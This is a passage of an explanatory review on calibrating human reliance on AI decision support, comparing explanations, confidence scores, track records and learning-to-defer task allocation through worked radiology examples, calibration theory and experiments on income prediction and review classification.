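# Task Allocation, Confidence Scores and Explanations as Ways to Calibrate Trust in AI Decision Support

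## What calibrated trust means, and the proposal to rely less on explanations

AI decision support is software that advises people on decisions they still have to make, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether an applicant will repay a loan. Calibrating trust means helping people follow the advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. For years, the favoured way to do this was to explain the AI's output. In *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022) suggested that other tools may work better, particularly telling people how confident the AI is and how well it has performed, and dividing the work between person and machine as it proceeds.

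If an AI wrongly marks a mammogram as suspicious and the radiologist accepts its answer, a healthy woman has a needless biopsy because of over-reliance. If the AI is right and the radiologist dismisses the warning, a cancer goes untreated because of under-reliance. The harms are reversed when the AI calls a scan clear, since accepting a wrong answer then means missing a cancer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these errors, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people both to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference, so a radiologist who suspects a mistake but signs the report anyway has still over-relied.

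### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review from when automation meant systems such as autopilots and factory controllers, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after the automated navigation failed, until it ran aground. In another, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See used older terms for these failures, calling the first "misuse" and the second "disuse".

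In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation completely but have no time to switch it on, or may decide that doing so is not worth the effort. Workload and self-confidence can also keep trust from leading to use. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

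Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe people who say they trust an AI system but don't use it, and people who call AI untrustworthy but change their moral judgements on its advice. They add that many trust questionnaires mix questions about the person's attitude with questions about how reliable the system seems. Some philosophers argue that trusting a machine is a conceptual mistake, because real trust needs a trustee with motives. Measuring behaviour avoids that dispute, because researchers can record whether a radiologist changed her answer after seeing the AI's advice, regardless of how she feels about the AI.

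### How to measure reliance

A common design asks people for their own answer, shows them the AI's, and then asks for a final decision. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for what can happen next. The simplest is the agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. It says little about influence, since the person may have held the same view all along. The more telling measures therefore use only the cases where the two disagreed at first:

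- **Switch fraction:** decisions where the person moved to the AI's answer, divided by all decisions with initial disagreement.
- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who always keeps their own answer scores the reverse. Good calibration needs both scores to be high, which can't be determined from a single number for how much people relied on the AI.

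Some experiments don't collect a first answer, but researchers can still count how often people agree with correct advice. They can also measure error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replace with the right one. Rejecting a wrong answer is enough when there are only two options, such as whether or not a scan shows a tumour, but a doctor choosing among ten diagnoses can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

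A hypothetical example shows why these figures have to be kept separate. Suppose an AI reads 100 scans and gets 80 right, while a radiologist working alone gets 72 right. A hospital tries three ways of displaying the AI's advice.

| Display | Follows right advice (of 80) | Follows wrong advice (of 20) | Overall agreement | Error recovery | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 8 | 70% | 60% | 74 |
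| B | 76 | 18 | 94% | 10% | 78 |
| C | 74 | 6 | 80% | 70% | 88 |

Going from A to B raises agreement by 24 points and accuracy by four, so a researcher who looked at either figure alone would call B an improvement. But the radiologist now catches two of the AI's 20 errors, down from twelve, and the hospital would do better to use the AI's answers without her. Only C achieves complementary performance, meaning that person and AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone, and it does so with less agreement than B. B would still rank first by the standard of earlier research, which concentrated on getting people to follow advice as much as possible, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions.

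Lee and See called trust calibrated when its level matches what the automation can do. They added two terms: "resolution", how finely trust separates good performance from bad, and "specificity", whether trust follows a particular function or moment. Calibrated trust in this more demanding sense varies from case to case. If an AI reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, a radiologist who gives every scan 80% trust matches its average but doesn't know which 20 answers to question.

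### The tools on offer

The explanations in dispute are mostly local ones, which concern a single output. For a loan model, the explanation can be a list of feature weights, which show how far income, debts or missed payments pushed the applicant's score up or down. For images, it is usually a heatmap, which colours the regions that most affected the output. A language model can produce a written rationale. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk on his research, Bhatt describes two other popular styles. One points to the training examples that mattered most for the output. The other, the counterfactual, tells the applicant what would have to change to get a different answer. He also reports that interviews with 50 people from 30 organisations found that organisations used explainability for internal debugging and had not clearly defined its goals. An engineer looking for a bug needs different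 information from a heatmap than a radiologist deciding about a biopsy does.

A confidence score, such as "tumour, 92%", is the AI's estimate of the chance that an output is correct. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence are correct. This calibration is a property of the AI, and it is easy to confuse with the calibration of a person's trust. A radiologist can follow the scores faithfully and still go wrong if the scores are inflated.

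A track record is the AI's measured performance, either on all cases (right on 80 of the last 100 scans) or only on cases like the present one (right on 11 of the last 20 scans of dense breast tissue). The second kind is harder to supply, since someone has to decide which cases are similar and collect enough of them, but it gives the radiologist a reason to treat one scan differently from the next.

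In their review, Lee and See held that trust in automation rests on information about its performance (what it does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why someone built it). Explanations give information about process. Track records give information about performance, and a confidence score is something like a forecast of performance on one case. On this reading, the 2022 proposal shifts the emphasis from process to performance. Lee and See would probably have resisted a complete switch. They thought people use each kind of information to draw inferences about the others, so that understanding the process helps them estimate performance, and they warned that trust based on only one kind can be volatile. That is a reason to keep some explanation even where people rely mainly on performance data.

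Dynamic task allocation is a different sort of tool because it changes who decides. In one form, software routes each case. For example, the AI decides the scans it handles well and passes the rest to the radiologist, which is called deferral. In the other, control switches over time, as when a driver turns off cruise control. A division of labour that managers set in advance and never revisit is fixed, not dynamic, allocation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports the criticism that the standard scales of automation levels focus on fixed allocation and treat people and machines as interchangeable.

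In earlier work on allocation, *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) examined how people who supervise a reliable machine tend to become complacent. They concluded that nothing directly cures this, so designers have to work around it, and that the most promising way is to leave the person "something vital and absorbing to do". At a border, for example, electronic gates can check passports while customs officers and sniffer dogs handle the parts that machines do badly. The officers give their own parts full attention and ignore the passport check. Where a person and a machine share a skill, control can pass back and forth, which also keeps the person in practice.

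They attached strict conditions to task allocation. In high-stakes work, the machine should generally be given only tasks it performs better than people and almost without error, since otherwise somebody has to watch it and the complacency returns. Passing control back and forth is dangerous unless person and machine are about equally good at the task. These conditions are easy to overlook when task allocation is listed beside confidence scores, as though it were another display feature. Allocation is also an odd fit for the category of trust calibration, because a radiologist who never sees the scans the AI settled can't over-rely on it for those scans, though she can't catch its errors on them either.

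### The argument of 2022

The 2022 paper places users on a spectrum from "loafing", extreme complacency towards the algorithm, to "opposition", extreme distrust of it. The ideal, "algorithmic vigilance", lies between them. Bhatt's talk describes the steps along the spectrum by how many decisions a person aligns with the model. A person aligns all decisions in loafing, most in "appreciation", few in "aversion" and none in opposition.

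The scale describes attitudes well enough, but it can't measure vigilance, because it counts how often people follow the AI, not whether they follow it when it is right. With display C, the radiologist followed 80 of 100 recommendations and got 88 scans right. If she had followed 80 at random, about 64 of those would have been right and 16 wrong, and she would have got 68 scans right, fewer than when working alone. The scale would place her at the same point in both cases. And if an AI is right 95% of the time, a perfectly vigilant person agrees with it on 95% of cases and looks like an appreciator.

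Zerilli and his co-authors mainly argue that transparency should not be equated with explainability, though they accept that it may be crucial for appropriate trust. The reading notes *Zerilli2022TransparencyModulates*, which quote the paper page by page, list four forms of transparency. The first is explanations, which can backfire. Too much information can lead people to follow a mistaken model, and a confusing explanation can put them off a good one. The second is performance feedback, which the paper thinks should be continuous rather than a cumulative score, so that users can see how they and the system currently compare. The third is confidence information, which "may improve trust calibration" if it comes in a suitable format. The fourth is user control. The paper argues that people who can adjust a forecast even slightly will keep taking an algorithm seriously after seeing it err.

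That last argument shows how easily uptake can be mistaken for calibration. *Putting a human in the loop*, an experiment on this kind of adjustment, found that it increased uptake but decreased accuracy.

The review claims cautiously that dynamic task allocation and the communication of confidence and performance "may ultimately prove more useful to users than explanations", and "significantly more effective in promoting vigilance". This is a forecast based on a literature the authors themselves call emerging. They leave open how the size, frequency and type of errors affect the loss of trust, and how the forms of transparency compare in restoring it. An earlier paper, *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, had instead proposed using explanations and confidence together.

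The authors also expect that, in the longer term, curbing aversion will matter more than curbing excessive trust. The 2019 paper suggests this is because once a system is far better than the people it advises, it hardly matters if they follow it without thinking. If an AI is right on 99 scans out of 100, for example, a radiologist who always agrees makes one error, while one who overrules ten scans at random makes about eleven. People do seem prone to overruling good advice, since they tend to lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistakes.

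There is also a good case for worrying about overreliance. Part of it comes from the same 2019 paper, which calls automation most dangerous when it is reliable most of the time. A system has to pass through that stage on its way to near-perfection, and may stay there for years. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showing that as failures become rarer, it costs an organisation more to keep people watching for them, and the rare failure may be very expensive. Weller and Bhatt, two of the 2022 paper's three authors, have since returned to the other end of its spectrum with Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues. Their paper, *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, studies people who follow a machine's recommendations because they are reluctant to think them through. How much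 aversion matters compared with loafing seems to depend on how good the AI is and how serious its remaining errors are, and both vary greatly between jobs.

"More useful" also has to be defined before anyone can test the claim. Display B was useful if the aim was to get more correct decisions than with A, but harmful if the radiologist was there to catch the AI's mistakes. A confidence score might help a lay person who has no other way to judge the advice but add nothing for a specialist who can see the tumour. Results can also point the other way, as in the experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*. The proposal therefore needs to specify what the alternatives do better than explanations, for whom, and by which measure.

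## What theory says confidence and task allocation can achieve

Confidence scores and task allocation can improve decisions only if a person or program can use them to identify cases where the AI is likely to be wrong and the human decision-maker is likely to be right. Theorists have worked out how large the gain can be and why even an accurate score can lead a sensible person to the wrong decision.

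### What makes a confidence score useful

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfectly calibrated confidence with this formula:

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

A perfectly calibrated AI is right as often as its confidence indicates. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error measures how far a real system falls short of this. To calculate it, researchers sort the system's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

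Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an older five-layer one but badly overconfident, while the older one's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. On most datasets, a correction with a single adjustable number removed much of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Calibration is therefore fairly easy to achieve, as long as new cases resemble those used to fit the correction.

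A calibrated confidence score can still be useless. Suppose two AIs each read 100 scans and get 80 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 80%. The second gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 95%, and 57 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 57.5%, and 23 of those are right. Both AIs are perfectly calibrated, but only the second AI's scores help a radiologist choose which scans to check. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists the constant score among the ways to "cheat" calibration.

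The constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, which *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The constant score has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing, and the varied scores have an AUC of 0.78. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. It is 0.16 for the constant score and 0.126 for the varied ones.

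An AUC of 0.78 is about what language models achieve. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, for a method that samples several answers and checks how much their meanings differ. In the paper's simulation, using scores with an AUC of 0.71 to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct answers. Even with an AUC of 0.85, about 28% were discarded. Choosing the best-calibrated method does not solve this, because *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers.

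Scores that discriminate but aren't calibrated can also lead to bad decisions. If the AI with varied scores gave 99% and 80% instead of 95% and 57.5%, it would rank its answers as before and keep its AUC of 0.78. But a radiologist who knows that she is right 75% of the time would now defer to it on every scan, including the 40 on which she is more accurate.

### Who should decide each case

Let a(x) be the chance that the AI is right on case x, and q(x) the chance that the person is. If the AI decides, the chance of an error is 1 − a(x), and if the person decides, it is 1 − q(x). Giving one case to the person doesn't change the chances on any other case, so the total number of errors is smallest when each case goes to whoever is more likely to get it right:

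The AI decides if a(x) > q(x). Otherwise the person decides.

Suppose the AI with varied scores works with a radiologist who is right 75% of the time on every kind of scan. The AI should decide the 60 scans where it is 95% right, and she should decide the 40 where it is 57.5% right. Together they would get 57 + 30 = 87 of the 100 scans right, compared with 80 for the AI alone and 75 for her alone.

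On the 40 doubtful scans, the AI would have made 17 errors. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she corrects about 13 of those errors but gets about six scans wrong that the AI would have got right, a net gain of seven. Handing a case to a person always carries some risk of replacing a correct AI answer with a wrong one.

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an earlier form of this rule from pattern recognition, where a machine can refuse to answer. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a fixed penalty of d, the best policy is for the machine to answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − d. Chow's rule doesn't consider who handles the rejected cases. It gives the best result in the example because the radiologist has the same 25% chance of being wrong on every scan, so d is 0.25 and the threshold is 75%.

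People are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which introduced the term "learning to defer", gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A fixed threshold would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. Suppose the radiologist gets 55 of the AI's 60 high-confidence scans right but only 20 of the 40 low-confidence ones. She still gets 75 right overall. Chow's rule with a threshold of 75% would now produce 77 right answers, 57 from the AI and 20 from the radiologist, which is three fewer than if the AI had decided every scan.

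A system that learns to defer therefore has to learn about the person as well as the task. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, have it minimise this quantity:

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓₑₓₚ(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

- **x, y and m** are the information available to the AI, the correct answer and the person's answer.
- **h** is the classifier, and h(x) is its answer.
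- **r** is the rejector, which routes the case. It keeps the case for the AI if r(x) = 0 and defers to the person if r(x) = 1.
- **ℓ and ℓₑₓₚ** are the costs of letting the AI or the person decide. The person's cost can include her time as well as her errors.
- **1{...}** equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if it doesn't, so each case incurs only one of the two costs.
- **E** is the average over all cases.

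If each error counts as a loss of 1 and the person's time as 0, L is the share of final decisions that are wrong, which is 0.13 in the example with 87 right answers. Mozannar and Sontag prove that giving each case to whichever of the person and the model is more likely to be right minimises L. Madras and colleagues had earlier used an objective of the same form, and proved that it reduces to learning with a reject option when the person's loss is the same on every case.

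Computers can't easily minimise L directly. Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "defer" as one more answer the classifier can choose, and they supply a smoother objective that leads to the same routing rule. Training needs records of what the person decided on cases with known answers. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling such records from many people. Researchers have since tested deferral systems on patient data.

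Training the classifier and the rejector together can also work better than adding a threshold to a finished model. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with a large group, on which the expert is always right, and a smaller one. A simple classifier that has to fit everybody may fit neither group well. The team would do best if the classifier specialised in the smaller group and passed everyone else to the expert, even though that classifier would perform poorly by itself.

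### The same rule in different hands

If the radiologist could see the AI's confidence and knew that she was right 75% of the time, she could apply the routing rule herself and also reach 87. A confidence display and a deferral system can use the same information, but they differ in who applies the rule.

People are unlikely to apply this rule perfectly. If the radiologist prefers her own answer on a fifth of the confident scans and follows the AI on half of the doubtful ones, with no further clue to who is right, her accuracy is about 81% and she loses most of the possible gain. The table compares this with the other arrangements. It also includes a radiologist with the same overall accuracy who is right on 85% of the scans where the AI is confident and 60% of the doubtful ones.

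| Arrangement | Right on 60 confident scans | Right on 40 doubtful scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 57 | 23 | 80 |
| Radiologist with even accuracy, alone | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| The same radiologist, best routing | 57 | 30 | 87 |
| The same radiologist, using the display imperfectly | 54.6 | 26.5 | 81.1 |
| Radiologist with uneven accuracy, alone | 51 | 24 | 75 |
| The same radiologist, best routing | 57 | 24 | 81 |

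With the uneven radiologist, perfect routing adds only one correct answer, because the scans that are hard for the AI are also hard for her. No display could do better with the same information. Displays and deferral systems can only improve accuracy if the person makes different errors from the AI. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy encountered this problem in an experiment where people and the AI tended to make the same errors.

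The table also shows that the same trial result can have different causes. If a hospital measured 81 correct answers, its radiologist could be misusing a helpful confidence score, or using it perfectly but unable to improve much on the AI's accuracy. Training might help in the first case but would be wasted in the second. To know which case it has, the hospital would need to measure how well she does unaided on the scans where the AI is unsure.

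*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a small gain from routing. The researchers compared answers from GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, with answers from people recruited online, using questions on specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. Software then chose between the two answers by calibrated confidence, using thresholds the researchers had tuned on separate questions. The model alone got 68.9% right and the combination 69.3%, a gain of about four questions in 952.

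People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which limited how much any routing could improve the results. The model's confidence was also similar for right and wrong answers, so the software couldn't identify the questions where people would have helped. On a subset of questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people were right 28.4% of the time, so deferring all of those questions to people would have made the results worse. Specialists might have done better on the technical questions than the lay participants did, so the size of the gain may differ in a hospital. But the experiment shows that the model's low confidence is a poor reason to hand a question to someone who is even less likely to answer it correctly.

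In theory, displaying confidence scores has one advantage over having software allocate tasks, because it lets the person use information the software can't observe. Suppose that on some type of scan the AI is right 80% of the time. The radiologist is right 95% of the time if the patient has told her about an old injury and 60% of the time otherwise, and the two situations are equally common. Allocation software without access to these conversations can use only her average accuracy of 77.5%, so it leaves every scan to the AI. She could instead take the scans where she has been told about an injury and leave the rest to the AI, which would raise accuracy from 80% to 87.5%.

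Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that, in general, a router makes the best possible choices only if its information is detailed enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the AI is. If the person's advantage depends on something the router can't observe, the router can at best use her average performance, and it will sometimes pick the wrong party. Their result also suggests a second limit. As a person's expertise becomes more intricate, the router has to learn more of it, and may eventually learn enough to make her unnecessary.

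### How calibrated confidence can mislead

A radiologist who uses her own knowledge has to combine her judgement with the AI's score. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, try to explain why people in some experiments decided better with uncalibrated scores than with calibrated ones. They assume that a rational person responds consistently to confidence, so a radiologist who would treat a patient when she and the AI are both 70% sure would also treat the patient if both were 80% sure, all else being equal. The paper proves that in some situations no consistent way of combining the two confidences leads to the best decisions, even though the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative.

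In a constructed example, an AI gives 100 scans a 60% chance of a tumour, and 60 of them have one. It gives another 100 scans a 40% chance, and 40 of them have one. The radiologist's own suspicions are weakly informative, since 42 of the 80 scans she suspects show a tumour (53%), compared with 58 of the other 120 (48%).

| | AI gives 40% | AI gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| She suspects a tumour | 32 tumours in 40 scans | 10 tumours in 40 scans |
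| She doesn't suspect one | 8 tumours in 60 scans | 50 tumours in 60 scans |

Tumours are rare when she is suspicious and the AI's score is high. This could happen if a harmless shadow often misleads both of them, while her suspicions about the other scans come from the patient's history. The best policy is to report a tumour when exactly one of them points to it, which gives 164 correct decisions out of 200. But when she is suspicious, that means clearing the scan because the AI's score is high, which no sensible radiologist would do without knowing the table. The best she can do while responding consistently is to report a tumour whenever either of them points to one, which gives 144 correct decisions.

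Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence "human-aligned" if tumours never become rarer as her confidence or the AI's rises. They prove that with perfectly aligned scores, some consistent policy is also the best one. One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, for the scans she suspects, the AI would replace its 40% with 80% and its 60% with 25%. For the others, it would replace 40% with 13% and 60% with 83%. She could then report a tumour whenever the score was above 50%, and get 164 scans right.

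This requires recording how confident the radiologist is before the AI shows its score. Most systems have no such step, and adding one would take time. Calibrating the scores also requires enough past cases at each level of her confidence, which may be hard to collect for a single radiologist.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked the theory against 15,063 predictions by 471 people, who judged the period of a painting, whether an online comment was sarcastic, the city in a photograph or a person's income. In all four tasks, people became more confident as the AI's confidence rose, as the theory assumes. They outperformed the AI alone on just the city task, where the scores were almost perfectly aligned. That fits the theory, but the tasks differed in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez say that only an experiment within a single task could show whether alignment was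 the reason. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), a later paper, reports an effect in its title.

The best score also depends on what the person needs it for. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices practised with one of three displays of the same AI, which was about 94% accurate, and then took a test without it. The paper concludes that the display that best reflects the AI's chance of being right isn't necessarily the best for teaching people to judge probabilities themselves. A hospital may therefore want its AI to use one display for training junior radiologists and another for reading patients' scans.

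### Why no fixed rule is safe

If people struggle to combine two sets of probabilities, a formula might do it for them, such as averaging the two or following whoever is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that no such formula comes with a worthwhile guarantee.

One theorem concerns yes-or-no questions and two or more parties, human or machine, who all give calibrated probabilities. A strategy is any fixed formula that turns these probabilities into an answer. It is reliable if, in every situation, it does at least as well as the least accurate party. This is a lower bar than complementary performance, which requires beating the most accurate party. Under the theorem, every reliable strategy essentially always follows the same party, and so involves no real collaboration.

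A failure is easy to construct. Suppose a radiologist and an AI answer the same 100 questions and give each answer a confidence of either 90% or 60%. They give the same answer when their confidence is equal and opposite answers when it differs.

| Confidence | Cases | Radiologist right | AI right | More confident party right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 90% | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Radiologist 90%, AI 60% | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
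| Radiologist 60%, AI 90% | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Both 60% | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 84 | 76 |

The radiologist and the AI are each right on 72 of the 80 questions they answer with 90% confidence and on 12 of the other 20, so both are perfectly calibrated. But following the more confident one gives 76 correct answers, eight fewer than either would get alone, and averaging their probabilities gives the same 76. This can happen because the radiologist's 90% confidence matches her accuracy across all the questions she answers with that confidence, but may not match it on those where the AI disagrees with her.

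Peng and colleagues identify one exception. If a calibrated party is completely certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1, following it is always safe, because nothing anyone else knows can change the answer. Even 99% confidence isn't enough for this guarantee. They suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes.

The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It also applies only to formulas chosen without knowing how the parties' answers relate to each other. Peng and colleagues point to two ways around this limit. Combining answers can work if the parties err independently, as when many people guess and their mistakes cancel out, but nobody can guarantee that a radiologist and an AI will do so. The other way is to collect data on how the two perform together. In the table, such data would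 show that the less confident party is right whenever they disagree, and following that party would give 92 correct answers. Learning to defer relies on this kind of data. So did the earlier calculation that routing would give 87 correct answers, because it assumed knowledge of how well the radiologist does on the scans where the AI is unsure.

Nalisnick and colleagues found a related problem with a formula that combines a person's answer with the AI's probabilities. The formula assumes that the two are independent given the correct answer, so it counts the same evidence twice when both have seen the same picture. In a test with 28,997 human classifications of images, the best-calibrated AI never produced the best combined predictions. In a test on skin lesions, they simulated a person who knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, and the best-calibrated AI did produce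 the best combined predictions. Better calibration seems to improve the combined predictions most reliably when the person and the AI use different information.

### Which cases people can hand over

In many settings, a person decides when to use an AI and never checks its answer, as when a driver turns on a self-driving system or someone sends a shopping agent to buy a flight. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies how to build an AI for these settings. The person can base her decision only on what she can see. If two stretches of road look alike to a driver but one has a hidden driveway, she has to hand over both or neither. Greenwood and colleagues use the word "category" for a set of cases that a person can't tell apart. The AI also lacks some information, so it has its own categories.

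This explains part of what a confidence score contributes. If the radiologist in the routing example couldn't tell the AI's 60 strong scans from its 40 weak ones, she could only compare overall accuracy, which is 80% for the AI and 75% for her. She would give the AI every scan, and accuracy would be 80%. The score splits her single category of scans into two, which makes 87% possible.

The categories also affect which AI is best. In an example from Greenwood and colleagues, the person and the AI each sort cases into four equally common categories. The right action in each case is a number, such as the highest price worth paying for an item, and the penalty is the square of the distance between the chosen number and the right one. In one of the person's categories, the right action is always 40, so she never makes an error there. In the other three, it may be 0, 8 or 40, in a pattern that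 the AI can largely predict and she can't.

An AI designed to do well across all four categories has to compromise between the constant 40s and the rest. If the person handles the easy category herself and gives the AI the other three, the team's average penalty is 54.5. Since the AI never receives the easy cases, its designer can ignore them, and this redesign cuts the team's penalty to about 5.3. If the redesigned AI handled every case alone, its penalty would be about 268, compared with 202 for the original, so a buyer who tested both without a user would choose the one that performs worse with her.

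Finding the best design is hard in general because the designer must choose which categories the AI should serve, and each additional category doubles the number of possible combinations. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect no method to solve every large instance quickly. Their paper gives fast methods for special cases, such as when the person or the AI observes only a few features. A designer can also repeatedly retrain the AI on whichever cases people hand over. This often worked well in their simulations, though it can settle on a design that is good but not the best.

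Greenwood and colleagues' basic model assumes that the person knows, for every category she can recognise, whether the AI would do better than she would. They suggest she could learn this from her own experience or from other users. The radiologist would need a record of the AI's accuracy on each kind of scan she can recognise, and of her own accuracy on the same scans.

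## Experiments that compare explanations with confidence scores

If the 2022 proposal is correct, people should rely on an AI more sensibly when they see its confidence scores than when they see its explanations. The obvious test is to give one group explanations, a second group confidence scores and a third group only the AI's answers. Few researchers have run exactly this test, and their results conflict.

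### Guessing incomes

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people recruited online to guess whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age, occupation and marital status. Beside each fact, they saw how many in ten people with that characteristic earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, participants judged 40 more. For each of these, they gave their own answer, saw the information the AI provided, and then chose either their own answer or the AI's. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

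The first experiment had 72 participants. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, worded as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar individuals. Zhang and colleagues checked that these scores were well calibrated. They also showed each participant eight cases from each of five confidence bands between 50% and 100%. This gave participants many more low-confidence cases than they would normally see and lowered the AI's accuracy from 84% to 75%.

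People who didn't see the scores switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether it was sure or not. People who saw them switched much more often when the AI was above 80% sure, and slightly less often when it was below 60% sure. The scores had the same effect in the half of the groups that had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing the AI's answer. By this behavioural measure, showing the scores had the effect their supporters hope for, since people relied on the AI more when it was more likely to be right.

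Final accuracy didn't improve, however. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time, and they were less accurate than the AI in every confidence band, even where the AI did little better than chance. The routing rule would therefore give every case to the AI. A low score gave participants a good reason to doubt the AI, but their own answers were no better. When the score was very high, they mostly agreed with the AI already, so their extra willingness to switch to its answer changed few decisions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people and the AI were making errors on largely the same cases.

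Half of the groups worked with an AI that wasn't given the individual's marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and were told so. This was meant to give those participants an advantage, but it made no significant difference, perhaps because the AI was still 83% accurate on ordinary cases without that fact. Somebody who used the confidence scores perfectly would have followed the AI every time and been right in 75% of cases. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether people respond to the scores, but a poor test of whether the scores can improve decisions.

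The second experiment tested explanations. Participants saw a coloured bar for each fact, showing how far it pushed the AI's prediction above or below $50,000. The bars were meant to make people suspicious when the AI was unsure, because none would stand out. But participants switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every confidence level, much like those in the first experiment who had seen only that answer. People who had seen confidence scores switched significantly more often than either group. Participants could have judged the AI's certainty by adding up the bars of each colour and comparing the totals, but few people are likely to do that 40 times.

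Only nine people saw these explanations, and each comparison group also had nine. With groups this small, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which would mean that the average person in one group switched more often than nine out of ten people in the other. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller but still useful effect. Zhang and colleagues also recruited these nine people separately and compared them with people from the first experiment, so participants weren't randomly assigned to see explanations or scores. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how often their final answers matched the AI's, which is a looser measure than switching. The experiment gives no evidence that feature weights help, but it was too small to give much evidence that they don't.

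### Adding explanations to confidence scores

Several experiments before 2021 had found that explanations made people more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed such experiments and found that the AI alone was more accurate than people, with or without its help. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is so much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it will raise their accuracy, even if it also persuades them to accept its mistakes. They also reviewed the income experiment, for which they reported an accuracy of 73% for people with AI help and 75% for the AI alone.

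Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and AI were about equally good. Participants classified beer reviews or book reviews as positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 logic questions. Each condition had about 100 participants, who learned after every answer whether it was correct.

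One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The remaining groups saw the same information plus an explanation, which came in several versions:

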